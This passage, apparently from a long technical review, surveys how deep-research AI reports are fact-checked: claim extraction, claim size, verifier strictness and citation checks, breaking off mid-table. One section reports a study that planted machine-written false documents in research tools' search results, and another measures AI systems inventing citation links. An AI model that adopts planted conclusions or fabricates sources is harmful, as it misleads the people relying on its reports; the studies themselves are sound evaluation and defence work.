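Another option is to ask for a list of claims instead of a written report. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal et al., 2025) argues that the essential part of deep research is finding the claims and their evidence, and that writing them up is a separate task. Its benchmark, LiveDRBench, has 100 tasks, such as finding the material that has a given set of physical properties or listing every film that meets certain criteria. Each prompt includes instructions to answer in JSON, a structured data format, with labelled fields for the main claims and the subclaims that support them, so a program can read the claims without extracting them from sentences.

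A claim's contribution to precision is its own score, usually 0 or 1, multiplied by the average score of its subclaims. Suppose a tool proposes two correct materials but cites a nonexistent paper as the source of the second. The first contributes 1 and the second 0, so precision is 0.5. Java and colleagues give no credit for the second because the answer may have come from memory or a guess rather than research.

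On the materials tasks, OpenAI's deep research tool had an F1 score of 0.735 for naming the right papers and 0.504 for naming the right materials, but only 0.314 overall, because it often got one right without the other. A flat list of claims would have hidden this mismatch.

Asking a tool for a list directly still leaves some manual work. Gemini's tool ignored the requested format and wrote reports, so the researchers picked out its answers by hand. They also reviewed every claim from every tool and updated the answer key to include correct ones that were missing.

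The approach suits questions whose answers fit into known fields. For the migraine question, a field labelled "patient group" would force the tool to state whether the 30% applied to all 412 participants or only to 120. But an evaluator has to think of that field in advance. Users also read the report rather than the JSON. A tool could return a careful list of claims and then write "so it should be the first treatment offered" in the report, and a check of the list would miss it. Direct output is therefore a good way to test a tool's research, but checking the finished report still requires extracting claims from it.

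### How the extraction method changes the score

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) repeatedly scored about 6,000 biographies written by twelve language models, changing only how it extracted the claims. The average FActScore varied with the extraction method from 24.1% to 35.3%, and from 35.6% to 56.1% for the biographies written by GPT-4.

Most of this range comes from one poor method, PredPatt, which derives claims from the grammatical structure of a sentence and then uses a language model to turn the fragments into full sentences. Given a sentence about John Nash's bachelor's and master's degrees, it produced "The bachelor possessed a master's degree". Only 86% of its claims followed from the original text. Without PredPatt, the averages range only from 33.0% to 35.3%.

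The choice of extraction method still affects comparisons between models. GPT-4's score varied by five percentage points among the remaining methods, which is more than its lead over ChatGPT under any one of them. With PredPatt, GPT-4 dropped from first to third. Published scores are therefore hard to compare unless the evaluators extracted the claims in the same way.

To find out which method to trust, Wanner and colleagues devised DecompScore. It works like FActScore, except that the verifier compares each claim with the sentence it came from instead of with Wikipedia, and the result is a count instead of a share. For $N$ texts, where $A_y$ is the list of claims extracted from text $y$,

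$$\text{DecompScore} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{y} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[\text{the original sentence supports } a].$$

A method scores well if it produces many claims that the text really makes.

Their own method performed best on this measure. It draws on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, in which the simplest facts are that an individual has a property or that two individuals stand in a relation. All other facts are built from these. The method combines this with neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of meaning that treats an event as an individual too, so that the details of the event become separate facts about it. The first sentence of the migraine passage describes an event $e$, which one could write as

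$$\exists e\,[\text{enrolling}(e) \wedge \text{by}(e, \text{Halden trial}) \wedge \text{of}(e, \text{412 adults with migraine})].$$

Each part can become a claim, and "412 adults with migraine" splits further into a number, an age group and a condition. Wanner and colleagues broke down 21 example sentences this way by hand and put a selection of them in the prompt. Their method had a DecompScore of 42.3 claims per biography, compared with 31.7 for FActScore's own extraction and 20.0 for the coarsest method. The examples seem to explain the higher score, because two methods with the same examples but different instructions scored almost the same.

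*A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification* (2024) later used a similar definition but also required that a claim be verifiable and make sense out of context.

A high DecompScore doesn't necessarily mean a better list, though, because the score rises with every supported claim, including trivial and repeated ones. When Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze later applied a filter for repetitive claims to this method's output, the average fell from 43.5 claims to 24.0. Splitting true statements into smaller claims also makes each error count for less. The factual part of the migraine passage could be divided into seven claims: the trial took place in 2024, it enrolled people, there were 412 of them, they were adults, they had migraine, the drug cut their monthly migraine days, and the cut was 30%. Only the last is false, so the passage scores 86% instead of 67%, with no change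 to the text.

*A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends a simpler step, deleting any extracted claim that the original sentence doesn't support, so that the report isn't penalized for the extractor's mistakes. With the paper's own method, this removed only 1.2 claims per biography but raised the average FActScore from 33.0% to 35.6%. The filter can't restore claims that the extractor missed.

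### Splitting a claim without losing its context

Splitting a sentence into claims can remove context that a verifier needs, and restoring it through decontextualization can put several facts back into one claim. *DnDScore* illustrates this with a sentence that wrongly describes Quentin Tarantino as one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting it produces "He was a director", which a verifier can't check without knowing who "he" is. Decontextualizing that claim might produce "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which a verifier would reject because of the date, even though the smaller claim that he was a director is true.

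*DnDScore* addresses this problem by giving the verifier both the small claim and the fuller version, with instructions to judge only the small claim and use the other as context. In one biography, the extractor had given the wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name. The fuller version of the claim that he "began his wrestling career" failed because of the wrong name, but the claim passed when the verifier used the name only as context. Context can also show that a claim is false. "She wrote for the school's newspaper" passed on its own but failed when the context identified the woman and the university.

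On the same biographies, the average score was 33.0% for small claims checked alone. It reached 61.5% when the researchers added context before splitting and also showed the context to the verifier. Showing the context changed 17% of the verdicts on DnD's claims, nearly all from false to true.

Changes from false to true outnumbered the reverse by more than thirty to one. Wanner and colleagues explain that context makes true claims easier to confirm, which is plausible, since nobody can confirm a statement about an unnamed "she". But it could also be that a small, older verifier marks claims true more readily when given more detail. They support the method with examples rather than a test on claims with known answers, so a higher score doesn't show that the verdicts improved. For the migraine claim, the method would at least give the verifier the 412 participants along with the 30%. Whether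 that helps depends on how literally the verifier applies the instruction to judge only the small claim.

Much of this evidence comes from models several generations old. *VETSCORE* (Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent error rate. The system checks AI answers to veterinary questions against quoted excerpts from the cited articles, and gives more weight to claims that could cause harm. Gemini 3 Flash extracted the claims, and the researchers inspected its work on 120 randomly chosen segments, most of them about a sentence long.

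| Problem | Segments |
|---|---|
| The meaning changed slightly | 5 |
| The model didn't split the segment fully | 3 |
| A pronoun or similar reference stayed unclear | 2 |
| The claim was uninformative | 1 |

That makes 11 segments, or 9%, though with a sample this size the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 16%. Segments averaged about four claims each, so the share of faulty claims is probably closer to 2%. None of the claims was invented.

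Kartáč and colleagues call most of the problems minor and found they had little effect on the final scores. They also cite earlier work in medicine in which FActScore's extraction produced redundant, incomplete and invented claims, while VeriScore's often omitted claims. Gemini 3 Flash did better on short, well-cited veterinary answers, but a long report gives an extractor more chances to make errors about which patients or trial a sentence refers to.

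## How small a claim should be

A claim can contain a single fact, a clause, a sentence or a paragraph, and researchers have to choose between these sizes even if their extraction method makes no mistakes. They call this choice granularity, and it affects which errors a verifier can find and how often its verdicts are right.

### What a split gains and loses

Splitting a passage into small claims shows where any errors are and makes evidence easier to find. A search to check the Halden trial's enrolment only has to find the trial's results, while a search on the whole passage might return trial results, treatment guidelines and news stories.

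The main drawback of splitting is that it can remove links between statements. Splitting the migraine passage at "so", for example, means that nobody checks whether a 30% reduction in one trial is a good reason to prefer this drug to every existing treatment. It would not be a good reason even if the 30% had been right for all 412 participants, because the trial result alone doesn't show how well the other treatments work. A verifier that received the whole sentence could object to the inference.

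An extractor can also drop qualifiers. If the report had said that the drug cut migraine days by 30% "in patients with chronic migraine", leaving out those words would turn a true statement into a false claim.

Each extra claim also needs its own search and verdict, which costs money and adds a chance of error. These errors matter most when an evaluator counts a text as true only if every claim in it passes. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of true claims and its mistakes are independent, it would reject about 40% of entirely true texts split into ten claims. If the evaluator reports the share of supported claims, the same mistakes would lower those texts' scores by only five points on average. Many of the experiments on granularity use verdicts on whole texts, so their results may exaggerate how much splitting would harm a report scored by its share of supported claims.

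### Weak verifiers gain more from splitting

Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested three ways of splitting a text: FActScore's, VeriScore's, and one from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims. Their system retrieved evidence for each sub-claim, scored how well the evidence supported it, and combined the scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. The table gives balanced accuracy, where random guessing scores 50%.

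| Texts and verifier | Not split | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims, AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.3% | 56.9% |
| Wikipedia claims, MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 76.8% | 71.1% |
| ChatGPT answers, MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| ChatGPT answers, GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 64.4% | 57.9% |

On the Wikipedia claims, AlignScore, the weaker verifier, gained at most about two points from splitting, while MiniCheck lost three to nine. Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting generally helps weak verifiers and harms strong ones. The pattern does not always hold. GPT-4o-mini, the strongest verifier on the ChatGPT answers, gained two points with VeriScore, which produced five claims per answer, and lost seven with FActScore, which produced nine.

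They explain the pattern with a simple model. Let $A(k)$ be a verifier's accuracy on a text of complexity $k$. The original text has complexity $k_o$ and its sub-claims have a lower complexity, $k_d$. Then

$$A_{\text{whole}} = A(k_o)(1 - e_r), \qquad A_{\text{split}} = A(k_d)(1 - E),$$

where $e_r$ is the error from one retrieval, and $E$ is the combined error from splitting the text and retrieving evidence for every part. Suppose $e_r$ is 5% and $E$ is 15%. A weak verifier whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 80% on parts would improve from 57% to 68% overall. A strong one that rises only from 85% to 90% would fall from 81% to 77%. These figures are invented, and Hu and colleagues didn't measure the error terms, so the model explains their results without predicting the best size for a new verifier.

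To find the best claim size, one study assembled texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of sub-claims. Performance peaked when there were no more sub-claims than sentences, which is much coarser than FActScore's splitting.

Much of the harm seems to come from splitting answers badly. FActScore's method often broke simple facts into redundant pieces, and VeriScore's often left out context. When a language model checked FActScore's splits of the ChatGPT answers for such errors and revised the splits, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its accuracy on the unsplit answers.

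### Adding context, or matching the verifier

One compromise keeps claims small but restores the context that identifies their subject. Gunjal and Durrett (2024) call the results "molecular facts". *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) describes Gunjal and Durrett's method as adding context in a separate step after splitting. The method prioritizes making clear which person or thing a claim is about and adding as little as possible, according to the same paper. In the migraine passage, this would let a verifier search for the right drug, but the claim would still lack the patient group and the link to the recommendation, because a reader doesn't need either to identify the drug.

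Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, tried instead to fit the size of a claim to the verifier. They define a claim's atomicity as

$$\text{atomicity} = \log_2(\text{number of facts}),$$

so a claim with one fact has atomicity 0, and a claim with four has atomicity 2. To get claims of different sizes, they repeatedly merged pairs of the human-checked facts from FActScore. They then measured each verifier's confidence, the gap between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". A version of Llama 3 with retrieved evidence was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four.

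Lu and colleagues used this signal to train a small model that decides whether to split each claim further, rewarding splits that raised the verifier's confidence. On PerplexityAI claims containing two or four facts, accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points.

The results for ChatGPT's claims are much less encouraging. Lu and colleagues describe a negligible improvement in accuracy, but the figures in their results table average about 0.63 for their method and 0.74 for the alternatives. The scoring rule may explain both results. A claim counts as true only if all its parts pass, so a method that splits claims into many parts will label nearly all of them false. Several of the alternatives score exactly 0.835 on ChatGPT's four-fact claims and 0.392 on PerplexityAI's, as they would if they labeled every claim the same way. A method that splits less would label more claims true, which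 raises accuracy if most of the claims are true and lowers it if most are false.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this reading. In its tests, Lu and colleagues' method produced an average of 1.66 sub-claims per text, while FActScore's produced 22.92. Magomere and colleagues trained their own model to split texts, rewarding it both for correct verdicts and for clear, complete claims, and it averaged 8.14 sub-claims.

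| Method | Sub-claims per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1.66 | 65.9% |
| Magomere and colleagues | 8.14 | 71.8% |
| VeriScore | 8.33 | 69.8% |
| FActScore | 22.92 | 65.5% |

The two methods that produced a moderate number of claims did best. The two-point gap between them must have a cause other than the number of claims, perhaps that the trained model identifies causal and other relations before it splits a sentence.

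### Each part needs its own evidence

A good split may still fail if the evidence given to the verifier isn't matched to each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* by splitting 399 complex claims from Twitter rumours about breaking news into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators gave each sub-claim a verdict and marked the sentences in news articles that justified it. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged the original claims under several conditions.

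| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole claim and all its evidence | 0.564 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Sub-claims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.581 |
| Sub-claims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Akhter and colleagues conclude that splitting a claim helps only when each sub-claim has its own evidence and a reliable verdict. The second condition is demanding because correct verdicts on the sub-claims reveal much of the answer for the whole claim. Without those verdicts, the model did slightly worse with evidence matched to each sub-claim than with the unsplit claim.

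In practice, a verifier has to use predicted verdicts. When Qwen3-14B predicted the verdicts on a smaller test set, F1 was 0.596 with matched evidence and 0.434 with repeated evidence. The matched evidence still came from human annotators, so an automatic system would probably score below 0.596.

A research report can easily end up in the repeated-evidence condition because its citations usually apply to whole sentences. If a sentence is split into four claims, all four get the same source, and the verifier has to find the right passage for each.

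A verifier can also find evidence for every part of a claim and miss that the parts don't belong together. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) calls this "patchwork aggregation". Suppose a report claims that the Halden trial enrolled 412 adults and found a 30% reduction. One page might confirm the enrollment, while another reports the 30% reduction in a different trial of the same drug. Both parts would pass, although no single trial fits the whole claim.

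Dey and Collomosse split claims rigidly into who, what, when, where, why and how, using three language models on four datasets. Accuracy fell in ten of the twelve model-dataset combinations. In the worst case, Gemma2-9B's accuracy dropped from 88.7% to 61.1% on short claims based on Wikipedia. They then had the models compare the extracted evidence with the full claim again, which raised Gemma2-9B's accuracy on those claims to 78.7% and recovered 53.2% of the lost accuracy across the ten combinations.

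When the combined method judged a claim "supported", the cited text also implied the claim more often than when the model judged the claim directly, according to an automatic check. This was true in eleven of the twelve combinations. Splitting the claim and then checking the whole again may therefore be worth some loss of accuracy if readers need to inspect the evidence.

### Does splitting help, or just better instructions?

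Prompts that ask a model to split a text are often longer and more carefully written than the prompts they are compared with, so an apparent benefit of splitting could come from the instructions instead. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared prompts with a similar level of detail. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and decided whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all.

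Under one prompt, the judge had to split the candidate into claims and check each one. Under a second, it had to apply a rubric covering correctness, completeness and unsupported detail, without splitting anything. Under a third, it had to split the reference and check whether the candidate covered each part. The results for GPT-4.1 depended heavily on the task.

| Questions | Split the candidate | Rubric | Split the reference |
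|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| ASQA, on ambiguous questions | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| QAMPARI, on questions with many answers | 92.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

Half of the ASQA candidates were deliberately incomplete, though every statement in them could be true. A judge that splits such a candidate into claims finds nothing wrong with any of them and has no list of what is missing. GPT-4.1 recognized only 16% of the incomplete candidates by splitting them, compared with 87% by splitting the reference. The rubric mentioned completeness and the splitting prompt didn't, but the rubric still did better in a smaller test where both mentioned it.

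These results are stronger evidence about omissions than about false claims. On TruthfulQA, where the wrong candidates contradict the reference, splitting the candidate scored 0.5 to 3.3 points higher than the rubric for all four judge models. Zhang also relabelled 60 candidates by a looser standard, closer to factual correctness than to completeness. Splitting the candidate then beat the rubric by one or two answers for each of three judges, which is too small a difference to show which method is better.

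When the instructions are comparable and the judge already has the evidence, splitting a short answer seems to improve the verdict only slightly, if at all. Splitting might still help a verifier that has to search for evidence, which Zhang's judges didn't have to do. It also produces a list of specific errors, even when the verdict doesn't improve.

### Grouping medical claims into snippets

*MedSNIP* (Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) tested a unit called a snippet, which is between a single fact and a whole answer in size. A snippet is a group of related clauses that a verifier needs together to judge a medical statement. The study used 276 AI answers to medical questions, containing 5,755 atomic claims that physicians had labelled true or false. Six annotators grouped these claims into 2,524 snippets. For each claim, they asked whether a reader who saw nothing else could check that it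 was medically correct.

They merged claims in three situations:

- **Lists.** "The factors include the individual's age" needs the claim that these factors determine a safe dose of ibuprofen.
- **Causal or conditional chains.** One claim states that a negative hepatitis A antibody test doesn't rule out a past infection. Another gives the reason, that the antibodies may no longer be detectable.
- **Conclusions with their premises.** "Option B is the correct answer" needs the claim that describes the recommended treatment.

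A claim stayed separate if it was complete on its own, moved to a new topic, or added a distinct fact about the same subject. An isolated false claim also stayed separate from the true claims around it, so that grouping wouldn't hide the error. This exception depended on the physicians' labels, which an automatic system wouldn't have.

Iqbal and colleagues measured F1 on false claims. This score combines the share of false claims the verifier caught with the share of its rejections that were correct. GPT-5.4 produced the automatic snippets in the table by splitting each answer into atomic claims and then grouping them.

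| Verifier | Atomic claims | Human snippets | Automatic snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.321 | 0.431 | 0.429 |
| GPT-4o | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.301 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.340 | 0.389 | 0.350 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.344 | 0.401 | 0.330 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.235 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.238 | 0.278 | 0.201 |

Compared with atomic claims, human snippets improved the results of all six verifiers, but automatic snippets worsened the results of four. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that stronger verifiers need less splitting. The test of automatic snippets was also somewhat easy, because Iqbal and colleagues excluded snippets that combined true and false claims, where grouping is most likely to hide an error.

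#### Grouping or clearer wording?

Among the merged patterns, causal and conditional chains gained the most with GPT-5.4, 0.083. But claims that the annotators left ungrouped because they were complete on their own gained almost as much, 0.081. The annotators had also replaced pronouns and vague references, so clearer wording could explain part of the improvement. To separate the effect of grouping from that of wording, Iqbal and colleagues rewrote each atomic claim in the clearer style without grouping it, then compared these rewrites with the original atomic claims and the annotators' versions.

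| Claims | Original | Rewritten | Snippet | Share of gain from wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept separate | 0.365 | 0.449 | 0.454 | 94% |
| Merged | 0.273 | 0.306 | 0.399 | 26% |
| Merged causal or conditional chains | 0.245 | 0.279 | 0.383 | 25% |

Iqbal and colleagues attribute 74% of the gain on merged claims to grouping. Where claims were not grouped, wording accounts for nearly all the improvement.

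The gain from merging may be overstated, because merging also changes the share of units that are false. Between 6.5% and 10% of the atomic claims were false, depending on the type of question, compared with 13.6% of the snippets. F1 on false claims tends to rise when more of the units are false. For example, a verifier that caught half of the false units and wrongly rejected a tenth of the true ones would score 0.42 if 10% of the units were false and 0.47 if 13.6% were. Some of GPT-5.4's rise from 0.321 to 0.431 could therefore come from the higher share of false units rather than from better judgment. The paper's breakdown by pattern gives a smaller overall gain, from 0.359 to 0.427.

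Showing the verifier more context may work as well as grouping. When GPT-5.4 also saw the question and the full answer, atomic claims and snippets scored the same on two of the three parts of the dataset, with both at 0.475 on one part and 0.491 on the other. On the third part, snippets scored higher, at 0.518 against 0.485. All of these scores are higher than the 0.431 for snippets without context.

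#### What grouping costs

The human-made snippets reduced the number of units to verify by 56%. But an automatic system also needs compute to make the snippets, and splitting an answer before grouping the claims takes two model calls instead of one.

| Model that made the snippets | Cost for 276 answers | Total cost compared with atomic claims | Gain in F1 with GPT-5.4 as verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
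| GPT-5.4 | $23.63 | 19.1% higher | 0.114 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | $0.20 | 34.1% lower | 0.066 |

Using the cheaper model led to a saving instead of an extra cost, but the improvement was smaller. Grouping is also worthwhile only when there is enough text. On two datasets of mostly one-sentence texts, splitting and then grouping increased the total number of model calls by 14.5% and 27.1%.

### Keeping qualifiers attached to a fact

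TriQua, a method from Liu and colleagues, represents a simple fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For a more complex statement, it adds qualifiers such as a time, place, cause or restriction. It checks the fact and its qualifiers together but scores them separately.

The statement "France had a population of 64.5 million in 2026, excluding its overseas departments" contains a base fact, that France has a population of 64.5 million, and two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. A verifier checks all three together and marks any that are wrong. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores two out of three, whereas a method that treats it as one claim would give it zero.

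In the migraine case, TriQua could preserve "in patients with chronic migraine" if the report included those words, but it can't restore a qualifier that the report left out.

Liu and colleagues compared TriQua's scores with human scores for 157 ChatGPT biographies. With each of five language models, the average difference was between 0.079 and 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they scored each fact and its qualifiers as a single claim, the average difference rose to between 0.092 and 0.101. But the human scores came from FActScore's small facts, which favors any method that counts small units.

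On a separate set of short claims that came with evidence, checking each claim without splitting it still worked best overall.

| Method | F1 with Qwen3.5-397B | F1 with Qwen3.5-122B |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2% | 87.6% |
| TriQua | 85.9% | 83.5% |
| VeriScore | 83.6% | 82.5% |
| RefChecker, which uses facts without qualifiers | 81.1% | 81.5% |

TriQua did worse mainly because it rejected too many supported claims. A whole claim failed if the verifier rejected any one part, and the verifier was sometimes too strict about a detail. Liu and colleagues also found that some apparent errors came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset.

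### Choosing a size for long reports

These studies mostly used texts of a few hundred words or less, so their findings may not hold for a report of 5,000 words. They suggest starting with claims of about a sentence, the size that *DeepFact* uses, and splitting a sentence only when its parts can be judged separately. A number should stay in the same claim as the group of people it describes, and a conclusion in the same claim as the reason given for it. Two unrelated facts from different sources should become two claims, even if the report joined them with "and".

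It probably also makes sense to give a capable verifier the text around each claim, because GPT-5.4's results suggest that this can matter more than the claim's exact size.

Larger units make errors harder to locate, but an evaluator could check larger units first and split only the ones that fail. At MedSNIP's average of 2.3 claims per snippet, a report with 300 atomic claims would have about 130 snippets. If a fifth of the snippets fail, checking each of their claims separately adds about 60 verdicts, for a total of about 190 instead of 300. But a false claim inside a snippet that passed would not be checked again.

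A checker could divide the migraine passage into two units, one with the year and the enrolment and the other with the 30% figure and the recommendation. The second unit would fail. Splitting it would show that the figure is wrong for the trial as a whole, and checking the "so" separately would show that the recommendation wouldn't follow even if the figure were right.

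## Deciding whether a claim is true

The verdict on a claim depends on how strict the verifier is and where it looks for evidence. A lenient verifier might accept the migraine claim because "30%" appears in the trial's results, while a stricter one would check which patients the figure describes.

### What a verdict requires

*DeepFact* counts a sentence as supported only if sources back every factual part of it, any inference from them is valid, and no equally credible source contradicts it. A sentence is contradicted if a reliable source refutes any part and nothing equally strong backs that part. All other sentences are inconclusive, including those for which the verifier finds no evidence. The migraine claim is contradicted because the trial's result for all participants was 8%. If only the result for the 120 patients with chronic migraine had been published, the claim would be inconclusive.

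Evaluators can disagree about whether a claim is true even when the rules are precise. SciFact, a dataset of labelled scientific claims, includes the claim that ADHD drugs don't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. The dataset labels it true because one study found no increase. DeepFact-Eval, an AI verifier, rejected it, citing newer research that links long-term use to a broader group of conditions, including high blood pressure. A literal reader could object that high blood pressure isn't an acute event like a heart attack. The right verdict depends on whether the evaluator wants to judge the claim's literal wording or the impression it gives.

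Dates cause similar trouble. In *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on 230 real-world financial questions, the AI auditor must interpret "latest" as of when the agent wrote its answer. It can refute a claim only with evidence about the same period, and must leave a claim unverified if there isn't enough evidence either way. Without such rules, it would mark a share price that was correct when the agent wrote it as wrong once the price changed.

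### Checking the cited page

The narrowest check compares a claim with the page that the report cites for it. In DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks that other evaluators often reuse, a check called FACT pairs statements with their cited web addresses, and a language model decides whether each page supports its statement. DeepTRACE, the audit that found citation accuracy between 40% and 80%, also compares claims with their sources. The verifier doesn't need to search for evidence, and anyone can repeat the comparison by opening the same page.

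A claim can be checked against the page it cites only if that page exists. For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, researchers wrote a program that requested every web address in a large set of AI answers. It counted an address as dead if the request failed or returned an error, unless the site seemed only to be blocking automated visitors. The program then looked for an old copy of each dead page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. If there was none, the researchers concluded that the AI system had probably made up the address.

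| System | Links checked | Dead | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Eight models with web search | 7,839 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

Most of OpenAI's dead links led to pages that had once existed, while most of Gemini's led to pages that probably never existed. The figures in the last column may be somewhat too high, because the archive doesn't have a copy of every real page. These systems are from 2025, and dead links are among the easier faults to fix. When the researchers gave three models a link-checking tool and let them revise their answers, the share of dead links fell from 4.9–16.0% to below 1%. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse because it kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.

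A working link shows that the cited page exists, but not that it supports the claim. Checking cited pages also leaves uncited claims unjudged, unless the evaluator traces them to an earlier citation, as Han and colleagues do in *DEER*.

### Searching beyond the citations

The alternative is to look for evidence regardless of what the report cites. FActScore did this with Wikipedia, and SAFE extended the search to the whole web in 2024. SAFE runs a series of Google searches for each atomic fact and judges the fact from the snippets on the results page. A snippet is usually enough to confirm someone's date of birth, but it is much less likely to show that a 30% figure applies to only 120 of a trial's 412 participants.

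*DeepResearchEval* uses an AI agent instead of a fixed series of searches. The agent divides the report into parts and extracts statements about things such as numbers, events, dates and people. It then searches for evidence on each statement, taking up to 30 turns, and can consult the surrounding text and the original task. It labels a statement "Right" if the evidence supports it, "Wrong" if the evidence contradicts it, and "Unknown" if there isn't enough evidence. The agent, which ran on GPT-5 mini, checked 100 reports from each of nine systems. The table shows six of these systems, with the shares of wrong and unknown statements calculated from the published averages.

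| System (2025 versions) | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 10.8% | 28.5% |
| OpenAI | 76.2% | 5.9% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
| Manus | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% |

All nine systems had more statements rated "Unknown" than wrong ones. The researchers take this as a sign that weakly grounded claims are a bigger risk than outright errors. That may be right, but "Unknown" also covers true claims whose evidence the agent failed to find, perhaps because it was behind a paywall or in a long document.

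DeepSeek made more errors per statement than OpenAI or Gemini. The researchers also credit it with strong avoidance of false claims because its reports averaged only 1.81 wrong statements, but those reports were short, with about 25 checkable statements each.

To test the agent, four experts judged 80 statements, with "Wrong" and "Unknown" merged into one label. The agent agreed with them 73% of the time. One expert then re-examined 20 of the disagreements and sided with the agent in 70% of them. If the agent was right whenever it agreed with the experts, it was right about 92% of the time overall. But nobody rechecked the verdicts they agreed on, and the expert who re-examined the disagreements had help from GPT-5.2, which may have biased the result towards the AI.

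A search of the live web is also hard to repeat, because pages change and search engines reorder their results. *DR³-Eval* (Xie, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each research task its own fixed collection of web pages, 465 on average in the largest version. Each collection deliberately includes pages that are outdated, one-sided or inaccurate. Evaluators can all work from the same evidence, but they can't find anything outside it.

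### When the source is wrong

A verifier that reads only the cited page will approve a false claim if the page is wrong. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested how easily such claims get into reports. For each of DeepResearch Bench's 100 tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it, in the style of a research paper, news article, blog or social media post. They kept a document only if five AI models with web search all identified it as misleading. They then added these documents to the search results of two open-source research tools, each running on three language models.

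None of the reports adopted the false conclusions without the false documents, but 54.7% did when a single document was available. A report counted only if it endorsed the conclusion as its own, not if it merely mentioned it or argued against it. Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of its reports with one document and 54% with three.

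Reports adopted the documents' conclusion 61.0% of the time when the documents looked like research papers, compared with 37.5% for social media posts. The rate was 85.5% when the documents arrived just before the tool wrote its report and 40.5% when they arrived at the start, probably because later research sometimes displaced the early documents.

The experiment guaranteed that a convincing false document was there to find, so these figures don't estimate how often ordinary reports contain false conclusions. But a citation checker would have marked the false conclusion as supported in many of the affected reports, because the cited document contained it.

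A wider search is better protection, but it can return the same false document. Zhu and colleagues had a second agent check finished reports claim by claim while the false documents were still in its search results. For one of the research tools, this cut the adoption rate from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the language model. The models behind these agents had all recognized the documents as misleading when asked to judge them directly. A verifier therefore needs evidence independent of the report's sources, which excludes pages that only repeat them.

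Honest mistakes in sources cause the same problem. In *AgenticFinBench*, a user asked what Chapter 2 of *The Intelligent Investor* says. The agent answered that inflation averaged roughly 3% a year from 1915 to 1970, repeating an error in the reading notes it had found. The book gives about 2.5% for that period and assumes 3% for the future.

The benchmark's auditor checked about 233,000 claims from 18 combinations of AI models and software. It found 231 false claims that the agent's own material supported and roughly 1,300 that had no such support. Checking claims only against the agent's material would therefore have missed about 15% of the false claims the auditor detected. The real share is probably higher, because the auditor could reuse that material as evidence for supported claims and searched further only if it seemed insufficient or contradictory.

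### When a true claim has no source

The opposite case is much more common. The auditor in *AgenticFinBench* gives every claim two verdicts. It first checks whether the claim is grounded, meaning something in the agent's working record supports it. The record includes search results, retrieved pages and calculations, but the agent's reasoning doesn't count as evidence. The auditor then decides whether the claim is true, searching for more evidence if necessary. Only claims that are both ungrounded and false count as hallucinations.

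One agent, for example, explained that the cost of capital includes the interest lenders charge and the return investors demand. Nothing it had retrieved contained this definition, so the claim was ungrounded, but an outside source confirmed it.

If every ungrounded claim counted as a hallucination, between 42.72% and 91.45% of the flagged claims would be false alarms, depending on the system. The table shows the systems with the lowest and highest rates and two in between. Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, Claude Code and Pi are the programs that run the models and give them tools.

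| System | Grounded | Ungrounded but true | Ungrounded, undecided | Ungrounded and false | False alarms among ungrounded claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
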